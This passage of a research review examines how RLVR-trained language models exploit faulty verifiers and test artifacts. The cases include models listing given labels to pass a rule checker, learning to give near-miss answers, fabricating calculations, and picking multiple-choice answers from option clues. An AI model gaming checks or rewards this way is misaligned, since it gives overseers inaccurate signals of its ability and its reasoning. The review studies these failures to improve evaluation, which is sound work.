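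### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random verifier errors with errors that depend on something in the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3 7B to add and subtract long decimals, where they could check every answer exactly. The table shows the share of answers to 500 new problems that were truly correct after training. In these runs, the verifier accepted every correct answer, and in all but the first it also accepted some wrong ones.

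| What the verifier wrongly accepted | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random fifth of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| A random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Answers less than 10 per cent off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any response with a word that often accompanied sound working | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any response with a word that often accompanied poor working | 0.6 | 2.0 |
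| (Untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

The rows with random errors closely match blind guessing. Accepting a random half of bad responses affects the reward like guessing blindly between two options, and accepting a random fifth is like guessing among five. Even accepting half lowered scores by only 3.4 points for Qwen and 6.1 for OLMo. Rad and colleagues predict that random errors delay learning, although both models were still behind when training ended.

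Accepting near misses did much more damage. Within about 50 training steps, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get close. Nearly all responses then earned a reward, so the groups contained few differences in reward to learn from. The models stopped improving well short of the clean run, though they were still far better than before training.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned the whole style of working that went with each word. One style still produced mostly correct arithmetic. In the other, the models made up numbers and presented them as the output of a calculation they had never run. To find out what separates the two outcomes, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Common phrases that accompanied worse-than-average work led to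 collapse, and common phrases that accompanied better-than-average work led to a plateau. When a phrase was rare and accompanied poor work, the models stopped using it and learned almost normally.

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of the damage it will do. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because it pushed the models to over- or underestimate. How consistently the verifier rewarded a wrong answer mattered more. When the most harmful trigger earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Repeated runs and a 32B model gave broadly the same results.

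Near misses are the closest parallel to a multiple-choice question with weak distractors. In the earlier coat example, the right answer is 192 dollars and the other options are 150, 240 and 288. A solver who picks the nearest option earns the reward for any working that ends between 171 and 216, or from about 11 per cent below the right answer to 12.5 per cent above it. Egashira and colleagues didn't test questions with options, and a real set of questions would have margins of many sizes. But their result suggests that a model trained on widely spaced numerical options could learn to estimate and then stop improving.

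*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when such errors make the average reward rise while correctness falls. It proposes auditing a sample of the responses for correctness and using the results to correct the updates, which worked in simple simulated decision problems. Egashira and colleagues tried a related remedy on their models, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one for some steps. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps removed most of the damage from near misses, but preventing collapse required using it every second step.

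### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a weakness in an ordinary checker, rather than planting errors as Egashira and colleagues did. Each task describes some trains and labels them as eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the model's output gives the right label for every train in the task. A model can pass by listing the labels given in the question, without finding any rule.

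To detect this, Helff and colleagues checked each output again after renaming the trains and cars, which makes a list of the old names fail but doesn't affect a real rule. Of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano passed the ordinary check but failed the stricter one on 368, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort on 83, and GPT-5 on 4. Most of these were hard tasks. GPT-5 mini did no listing at its lowest reasoning effort, and more reasoning effort led to more listing.

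Models trained without RLVR never listed labels, and Helff and colleagues treat this behaviour as specific to RLVR. The comparison is only suggestive, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three OLMo models they tested went through RLVR without learning to list labels. The third, OLMo 3.1 32B, had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor and listed labels on 13 tasks.

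Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model on these tasks for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the stricter one. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had one run with each checker and covered one type of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the checker.

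When the model lists labels, it is copying information it already has rather than guessing, and its output isn't a correct answer to the question. The experiment still shows that a large answer space is no protection by itself. There are far too many possible rules for a blind guess to succeed, yet the checker accepted an output that was easy to produce and needed no reasoning.

### Why random rewards improved Qwen

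In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a coin flip to decide whether to reward each response. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong key raised it by 24.1 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. These results might suggest that rewarding a few lucky guesses does little harm.

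The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models trained on random or incorrect rewards mostly stayed level or got worse. A coin flip contains no information about which responses are right, so Qwen's improvement must have come from the model or the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened Qwen's existing habit of writing computer code as part of its working. Before training, 65 per cent of its responses contained code, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training on any of the wrong rewards, about 90 per cent or more of responses contained code.

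This habit can explain only about half of the gain that Shao and colleagues observed. If both success rates had stayed the same, a model that wrote code in every response would have scored 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. Gupta and Joshi describe the rest as disputed. One proposal is that GRPO's clipping rule favours responses that the model already finds likely, even when the rewards are random, but other researchers calculate that this effect is too small. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, may also have inflated the scores on MATH-500. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

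So the experiment shows more about Qwen and MATH-500 than about lucky rewards. A test on which a model can gain 21 points without any information about right answers is a poor way to measure the harm of occasional wrong rewards. The experiment by Lv and colleagues calls for the same caution. They measured 4.82 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B before training, whereas Shao and colleagues measured 41.6 per cent for the same model on the same test. Much of the model's recovery under reversed rewards may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

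Coin flips reward sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so they favor no particular habit. When rewards depend on the answer, however, a model that eliminates weak options earns more rewards than one that picks blindly, and training can reinforce that difference. Shao and colleagues also measured only whether the final answers were right, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the reasoning improved.

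### When guessing becomes a learnable error

Blind guessing resembles the random errors because training can't raise its success rate. It probably slows learning and somewhat lowers the final score.

Training can teach a model to guess when the guessing follows a rule, such as discarding implausible options, that succeeds more often than the model's average attempt. The model must also use the rule often enough at the start for training to reinforce it. This is most likely on hard questions with weak distractors, where attempts to solve the question rarely succeed and ruling out options is easy. Guo and colleagues' two-option experiments fit this account, since the weakest distractors did more harm than random ones.

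The model's reasoning will most likely plateau. A collapse like the one Egashira and colleagues saw is less likely, at least on the training questions, because a lucky guess still has to match a correct answer key. Accuracy on those questions can keep rising while the reasoning stays the same, and the weakness appears only on questions where the rule no longer works.

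## Audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model reasons better or has only found easier ways to the right answer. Several groups have therefore taken responses with correct final answers and checked, by reading them or having a model do so, whether the working supports the answer. The best-known audits grew out of a dispute about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is right.

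### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with RLVR with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one run on competition problems, 450 steps of GRPO raised the share of unseen problems Qwen2.5-7B solved in one try from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 tries from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but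 doesn't teach it new ones.

An obvious objection is that a model could have guessed its correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer to about 19 of the 30 problems with 1,024 tries at each, the most that Yue and colleagues used for their AIME curves.

They therefore removed the AIME problems that seemed guessable. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem many times without writing any reasoning, and dropped those it occasionally got right, for example in less than 5 per cent of tries. They kept problems it often got right this way, assuming these were easy enough to solve properly. On the remaining 18 problems, the base model still caught up with the trained one.

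The filter is sensible, but how many problems it removes depends on the number of tries, which the paper doesn't give. With about 510 tries per problem, a blind guesser would hit about 12 of 30 AIME answers, so some of the 12 discarded problems may be no more guessable than the rest. The filter also misses guesses that come out of written reasoning, as do similar filters that developers use on training data.

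Yue and colleagues' manual check is stronger evidence. They read every response that reached the right answer on problems that a model answered correctly in less than 5 per cent of its tries.

| Problems | Model | Rarely solved problems checked | With at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | Base | 6 | 5 |
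| AIME 2024, filtered | Trained | 6 | 4 |
| Mathematics with pictures | Base | 8 | 7 |
| Mathematics with pictures | Trained | 8 | 7 |

(The base model had a seventh rarely solved AIME problem, but its working skipped steps and the readers couldn't decide whether the reasoning was sound.) So most of these successes were not pure luck. But the AIME rows, where guessing matters most to the argument, contain only a dozen cases. They also can't show which model solves more problems soundly, because a problem leaves the "rarely solved" group once training has made it easy.

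Wen and colleagues' measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both the right answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 tries.

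That advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, a set of school contest problems, because the base model also found sound solutions given enough tries. There was no advantage on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues also compared a 7B model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning with the same model after RLVR. For large K, they found no distinct gap on either AIME test, even when they counted only correct reasoning.

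Both groups ask whether at least one response is sound, but they studied different models. Yue and colleagues read responses from a 7B model trained on GSM8K and MATH, while Wen and colleagues judged a 32B model with a different training set. RLVR may have added little in one case and more in the other.

The two groups also disagree on programming, where blind guessing almost never produces a program that passes a full set of tests, so guessing can't explain the whole dispute. Yue and colleagues found that the base model caught up, as it had in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tested two other trained models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, and both kept a lead over their common starting model at up to 1,024 tries. The difference most likely comes from the choice of models and how they were trained.

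### How strict is the judge?

Hundreds of thousands of responses were too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek as the judge. It checked each response three times for faults in calculation, logic and concepts, and for missing steps. They plotted the results under three rules, which accept a response if it passes at least one, at least two or all three checks. They acknowledge that the checks sometimes gave conflicting results.

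They also inspected problems where a model had a few right answers and the judge had rejected the reasoning behind every one, and they agreed that the errors were serious. But they don't report an error rate for the judge.

The two kinds of judging error have opposite effects on the gap that Wen and colleagues found. Suppose a model gives 20 right answers to a problem, all with flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of such responses. There is then a 64 per cent chance that the judge accepts at least one and the problem counts as solved. Wrong acceptances help the model that has more right answers with flawed reasoning, presumably the base model, so they would shrink the gap. Wrong rejections could create a gap if the base model's solutions are sound but untidy.

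How many mistakes a solution can contain and still count as sound is partly a matter of judgment. One AIME problem describes a town of 900 residents and asks how many own all four of certain items. Yue and colleagues print a base-model response to it as an example of correct reasoning. The response uses a valid method but gets two sums wrong, each by 100 (1,924 instead of 2,024, and 805 instead of 905). The errors cancel when the model subtracts one sum from the other, so its answer of 73 is right. A reader interested in whether the model knows the method might pass this response, but the judge should fail it because its instructions require reasoning free of errors.

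In a case that Wen and colleagues give as flawed, the model's reasoning is wrong, not just its arithmetic. Each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the question asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The model counts the colourings that work for each number of blue corners. For two, three and four blue corners, it gets 20, 40 and 46 by subtracting cases for reasons that make no sense. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets happen to add up to 106, so the final answer is right.

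In another of their examples, the model sets up a wrong formula for the volume of a tetrahedron, writes that it has calculated the values, and states the correct answer of 104 without any calculation. It may have guessed correctly from a thousand possible answers, or the answer may have been in its training data, since the 2024 contest took place before Qwen2.5 came out. Wen and colleagues found a wider gap on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Remembered answers can't explain that gap, though lucky guesses still could.

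### Flawed reasoning that is almost always right

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and judged its responses along the way. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, as their theorem predicts, but lagged behind accuracy. After about 400 steps, the model answered many training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question of this kind the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70 per cent of the right answers.

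Lucky guesses can't account for the other 30 per cent. The answers are whole numbers, so a model that guessed in 30 per cent of its responses would get most of those wrong, and its accuracy would be noticeably lower. The flawed responses must have reached the right answer nearly every time. The model may have memorised some answers after repeated exposure to the questions, or learned shortcuts that work on them. Alternatively, the judge may have flagged small slips and missing steps that didn't affect the answer.

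One of their other experiments supports the last explanation, at least in part. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on responses from different stages of training. Responses from later stages taught the model more, and this was generally true even of responses in which the judge had found errors. Copies trained on the finished model's responses came close to matching its pass@1 on both AIME exams. If the rejected responses had been mostly nonsense with a right number at the end, they would have been poor teaching material. (They may also have taught useful habits, such as working at greater length, that don't depend on every step being right.)

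Answer-only training could no longer remove the flaws, whatever they were, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response reaches the correct answer.

### Questions a model never learns

On questions that a model almost never solves, the reasoning behind its few right answers is worse. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models on mathematics problems and followed the questions that each got right less than 10 per cent of the time at the start. Some improved steadily. Others produced a right answer now and then, and so earned rewards, but were still below 10 per cent at the end. Chen and colleagues call these unlearnable. For Qwen2.5-0.5B they made up 30.2 per cent of the hard questions, against 25.6 per cent that the model learned and 23.5 per cent that it never got right. (The rest changed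 category between repeated runs.)

The researchers sampled 100 questions from each group and had GPT-5-mini score the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. The reasoning scored highest on easy questions and lowest on unlearnable ones. During training, scores rose substantially on the learnable questions but stayed low on many of the unlearnable ones, so the gap between those two groups widened. The paper shows the scores only as charts and reports no human check of them.

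Its examples are convincing, though. In one problem, Jason earns 1 dollar for his first hour of babysitting, 2 for the second and so on up to 6, after which the cycle starts again. The model had to find his earnings for 39 hours. Six full cycles pay 126 dollars and the last three hours pay 6, so the correct answer is 132. The model wrongly added up the first eight hours as 22 dollars, added 11 dollars for each of two later hours, and multiplied the total of 44 by 3 for no stated reason, which also gave 132. GPT-5-mini gave this solution 1 out of 5, but an answer-only verifier would have given it the full reward.

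Lucky guesses would produce this pattern, because a model that gets a question right only by guessing will stay near the guess rate however long it trains. About a quarter of the problems in MATH have a whole number from −10 to 10 as their answer. On these problems, a random guess among those numbers is right about 5 per cent of the time, below the 10 per cent line. One could test this explanation by checking whether small whole-number answers are more common among the unlearnable questions than the learnable ones, but Chen and colleagues don't sort the questions by answer.

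Their other results suggest that luck explains at most part of the gap between the groups. The gap remained when they changed the sampling so that every question supplied one right and seven wrong responses to each update. Stronger evidence came from fine-tuning the 0.5B model on right answers written by a 7B model, which improved it on the learnable questions but hardly at all on the unlearnable ones. The larger model's reasoning wasn't checked either, but it was probably sounder than the small model's, so some of the unlearnable questions may be too hard for a model of this size.

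Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the model represents these questions badly. They calculated how a right answer to each question would change the model's parameters and compared the directions of change. Easy questions changed the parameters in similar directions, while each unlearnable question changed them in a different direction. That fits their explanation, but it would also fit right answers reached by luck, since there is no reason why calculating (22 + 11 + 11) × 3 should help with another problem.

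### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A response can contain no errors and still reveal little about how the model got its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, captures how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote. They cut the reasoning off after the first k words or word fragments, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. They do this for every k up to the full length T, and average the distance between each p_k and the final probability p_T:

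CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are the same. A CIR near zero therefore means that the model's answer was already set before it started to write.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the written reasoning is sufficient on its own. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and show the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't.

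Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A clear argument with a false step in the middle can score well on both.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both counts are less than half, which supports the title's cautious wording but not a claim that RLVR usually makes reasoning worse. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

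To test whether reasoning improved accuracy, the researchers trained the model again on the same puzzles but made it answer without writing anything first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored about 5 points lower on average than the one trained to answer directly, while on the other tasks it scored 18 points higher. This is the best evidence in the paper because it compares accuracy directly, although the grouping of tasks still depends on CIR and GPT-4o mini's answers.

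Guessing explains little of this. Yu and colleagues favored tasks with several possible answers over yes-or-no tasks. Both measures ended near zero on tasks such as rotating a matrix and filling in a small sudoku, where the answer is a whole grid of numbers and a blind guess almost never succeeds. The model must have worked these out internally, without using the text it wrote. A large answer space makes guessing harder, but it doesn't force a model to write out the reasoning it actually uses.

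The size of the answer space affects the measures themselves. On a yes-or-no question, a model that knows nothing already gives its eventual answer half the time, so even reasoning that takes it from guessing to certainty can reach only about 31 per cent of the maximum CIR. SR is instead too high, because GPT-4o mini's two answers will often agree by chance when there are only two options. Comparisons between tasks with very different answer spaces are therefore unreliable.

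Yu and colleagues raised low CIR and SR scores in two ways. On eight of the worst tasks, they fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations written by a stronger model before RLVR. After RLVR, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, SR was about 0.65 instead of under 0.1, and accuracy was also higher. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

### A small answer space that resists guessing

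Answer-only training can also work well on a multiple-choice task. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial logic puzzles and rewarded only the final choice. (This is a different group from the one that studied GRPO's weighting of rare successes.) The number of training steps needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on validation puzzles grew as a power of proof depth. The exponent ranged from 1.05 for plain if-then rules to 2.60 for the most expressive logic, so doubling the depth required about two to six times as many steps.

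Each puzzle gives a list of facts and rules, such as "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and a handful of candidate conclusions, only one of which can be proved. The answer space is tiny, so by the reasoning of earlier sections this should be a bad task for answer-only training.

The wrong options are unusually convincing, however. Wang and colleagues build a complete proof for every candidate, then break all but one by removing a single fact or rule or, in some versions, reversing part of it. They choose the break at random, so its position doesn't reveal the answer, and most of the terms are invented words, so general knowledge doesn't help. A wrong option looks just like the right one until the solver reaches the broken step. Random guessing still works sometimes, but no obvious shortcut works better, so training has nothing to reinforce except finding the proof.

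High accuracy also means that few right answers are likely to be lucky guesses. If a model scores 90 per cent, blind guesses would make up about 4 per cent of its right answers with four candidates, and 11 per cent with two. But accuracy doesn't show how often the model wrote out a full proof, because the model could also have ruled out the other candidates. That is legitimate when exactly one option is right, though it doesn't prove the chosen conclusion directly.

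Training on the most expressive puzzles also raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points, which suggests that the models learned more than a trick for these puzzles. Answer-only rewards can therefore work with a small answer space when the questions are built to resist shortcuts. But these puzzles are much tidier than real questions, so the result may not hold for an exam with hastily written wrong options.

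### Searching for an answer that fits

A model may reach a right answer on a science benchmark by trying candidate answers until one satisfies the conditions in the question, which is neither a derivation nor a blind guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* looks for answers reached this way.

For example, one of the unlearnable problems that Chen and colleagues print asks for the positive whole number x for which x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379². The intended solution is to notice that the left side is the square of x² + 3x + 1, which gives x = 18. A solver who misses this can reason that x must be a little below the square root of 379, or about 19, and try a few numbers. The number 18 works, and since the left side grows with x, no other positive number can. This proof is valid, even though it skips the idea that the problem was meant to test.

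A search through candidate answers is less justified when the test is incomplete, for example when a formula matches the first three cases and the model assumes that it always holds. An auditor has to decide whether the test in a response is complete, and two careful auditors may well disagree.

Searching also weakens the protection that a large answer space gives. A model that can test 50 candidates before it answers effectively has 50 tries in a single rollout. Min-entropy describes only the first guess, so it is of little use for a question whose answer is hard to guess but easy to check.

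### Answer space or difficulty?

These studies differ in difficulty as well as answer space, and difficulty can matter more, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of answer space. The next table shows the share of right answers that would be lucky at a given success rate if every failed attempt ended in a blind guess.

| Success rate on the question | Whole number from 0 to 999 | Whole number from −10 to 10 | Four options |
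|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 12% | 78% |
| 5% | 2% | 95% | below chance |
| 1% | 10% | below chance | below chance |
| 0.2% | 50% | below chance | below chance |

On AIME, the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses rises from 2 to 50 per cent as the success rate falls from 5 to 0.2 per cent, even with the same answer space. Pass@k with a large k gives full credit for these rare successes. This is probably why Wen and colleagues found a much larger gap on AIME than on MATH-500, where the base model does better. It may also be why Yue and colleagues found sound solutions to nearly all of the rarely solved GSM8K problems, though their AIME sample is too small to establish a difference.

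Models also make more reasoning mistakes on hard problems, whatever form the answer takes, and a judge may find a long solution harder to mark. Chen and colleagues control for difficulty only roughly. Both of their hard groups began below a 10 per cent success rate, but a question at 1 per cent is much harder than one at 9 per cent.

The studies also used different judges. Yue and colleagues used human readers, Wen and colleagues used an 8B model to mark responses as sound or flawed, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score them out of 5. A response with two errors that cancel out could pass one audit and fail another.

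A cleaner comparison would keep the questions and the judge the same and change only the form of the answer. Guo and colleagues came closest when they compared spurious rewards on questions with two options and questions with ten, but adding options also made the questions harder. None of these studies includes such a comparison for open-answer problems, for instance by asking for a full expression in one version and a small whole number in the other, then comparing the reasoning at equal success rates.

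## Tests that hide the question or remove the options

A tester can find out how much the options in a multiple-choice test give away by hiding the question. If a model sees only the four options and still picks the right one much more than a quarter of the time, the options must contain clues, or the model has seen the question before. The score a solver can reach this way is called the shortcut accuracy.

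Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open-weight models the answer options without the question. They used three benchmarks: MMLU; ARC, a set of school science questions; and HellaSwag, where the solver picks the most sensible ending to a passage. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than a program that always chooses the letter most often correct. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 scored 58.5 per cent, about 33 points more than the program.

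Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the test. They showed the question with the options left blank or with all four replaced by the right answer, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models did little or no better than the program. This check would miss a model that remembered the answer's wording but not its letter. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they had to judge each option separately, so part of their success came from comparing the options.

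### Why ten options don't mean one in ten

Prompting a model reveals only the clues it already uses. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training. The last column of the table uses the standard correction for blind guessing, so 0 means no better than chance.

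| Benchmark | Options | Shortcut accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |

On MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about images, the model reached 51 per cent without seeing either the question or the image. That figure may be too high, because the benchmark contains each question twice, once as text and once as a screenshot, and Chandak and colleagues used both versions. Unless their random split kept the two copies together, about half the test questions had their other copy in the training half. Other evidence also suggests that the options contain clues to the answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the questions and options without the images, and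 the models scored between 22 and 33 per cent.

Ten options reduce the guess rate to one in ten only if all ten look equally likely. The makers of MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten by having GPT-4 Turbo write more wrong ones. A solver who could recognise all six additions would be back to the original four options. The trained model's 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro is what a blind guesser would get with 2.4 options, and its 39 per cent on MMLU corresponds to 2.6 options. By this measure, the six extra options made the answer no harder to guess. (The comparison is rough, because the makers of MMLU-Pro also removed easy questions.)

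Removing known clues can leave others in place. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and its options are less revealing to models that are only prompted. But the trained model scored 93 per cent on GoldenSwag, compared with 87 per cent on HellaSwag.

The same Qwen3-4B scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro's options before training, so the training made a large difference. The experiment shows that a small model can learn these shortcuts from answer keys alone. It used ordinary supervised training, with the right answer given for each question, so it doesn't show how quickly RLVR would teach them.

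### Letters, lengths and typical numbers

Models also choose some answers more often for reasons unrelated to their content. To measure how much the answer's letter affects scores, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D. The small Qwen3-1.7B's scores for the best and worst positions differed by 15.3 points when it answered directly, and by 56.9 when the prompt included five solved examples. Asking it to think step by step, without examples, reduced the gap to 5.1 points. GPT-5.2's gaps ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt.

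DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected by position when it reasoned at length before answering. The problem is worse outside English. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Reasoning doesn't always help smaller models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters made economic choices that had no right answer, and all four showed a stronger position preference when they explained their reasoning first.

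The position of the options matters most when a model is unsure. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and counted how often a model changed its choice. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the more accurate models changed their choices much less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). If a model changes its choice on 10 per cent of the questions, no rotation can move its score by more than 10 percentage points, because its other answers are the same in every order.

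A preference for one letter can raise the average score only if the right answers are spread unevenly over the letters. Language models that write test questions tend to spread them unevenly. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models tested made D the right answer too rarely. If D were never right, a guesser who knew this would succeed one time in three. Test writers can easily prevent this by shuffling the options.

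Shuffling the options doesn't hide their length. A careful test writer may add qualifications to the right answer and leave the wrong ones short, so picking the longest option can be a useful way to guess. To test for this habit, *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) pads one option with irrelevant detail, such as a remark about the food in Paris. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), models that process images preferred longer options. When the options differed only subtly, the models often chose the longer one against the evidence in the image.

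Open-answer questions have no option letters or lengths to exploit, but models also favour certain numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions most often chose 7 when picking a number up to 10, and tended to avoid round numbers. Guessing such numbers on problems it can't solve would probably help a model little, since even the most common answer in MATH is rarely right.

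### Reasoning models as test-takers

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the answer options. They define "exploitation" as any gain from the options beyond what blind guessing would add.

Large models typically scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without, far more than blind guessing can explain. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, since it already scored 77.3 per cent without them. When a reasoning model was right with the options but wrong without them, its choice was consistent with simply picking the option nearest to its own answer in only about 23 per cent of cases.

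Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with guessing. Options show the solver what form the answer should take and how precise it should be. Raman and colleagues also marked the open answers with fixed rules that may have rejected some correct ones. In their most useful comparison, the models reasoned without seeing the options, then chose one without further reasoning. Under those conditions, a model's multiple-choice score was a good guide to how well it did on open-answer questions.

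With the question hidden, every reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. But these were different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the advantage.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested this more directly by running the same 12 models with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. More reasoning effort added little to options-only accuracy. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on ARC from the options alone. In a small training experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO did not produce much higher options-only scores than supervised training.

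The researchers then read 180 of the models' explanations. Some relied on superficial clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, or inferred the question from the options. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83 per cent of the time if it chose the right answer and 9 per cent of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues therefore object to treating all options-only success as cheating.

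That is reasonable if the test is meant to measure knowledge and inference in general. It matters less to a developer who wants to know how a model will do without options, because working out the question from the options won't help there. The models' written explanations also may not show how they chose their answers, although the explanations passed three checks for consistency with those answers.

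### How a shortcut can leave the score unchanged

Hiding the question shows how well a model can answer from the options alone, but not whether it ignores the question when it can see it. To test this, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions where the right answer to each was a plausible wrong answer to the other. Both questions in a pair then had the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different right answers. A solver that ignores the question and always picks the same option gets exactly one of the two right.

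Balepur and Rudinger collected 820 such questions and tested 12 models on them. Any model that owed its high rank on the original datasets to shortcuts should have dropped in rank on the new set, but none dropped markedly. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed places. They concluded that the models did not rely on the options alone when the question was visible. The evidence is strong for the rankings but weaker for the scores, because a shortcut that helped all 12 models equally would leave their order unchanged.

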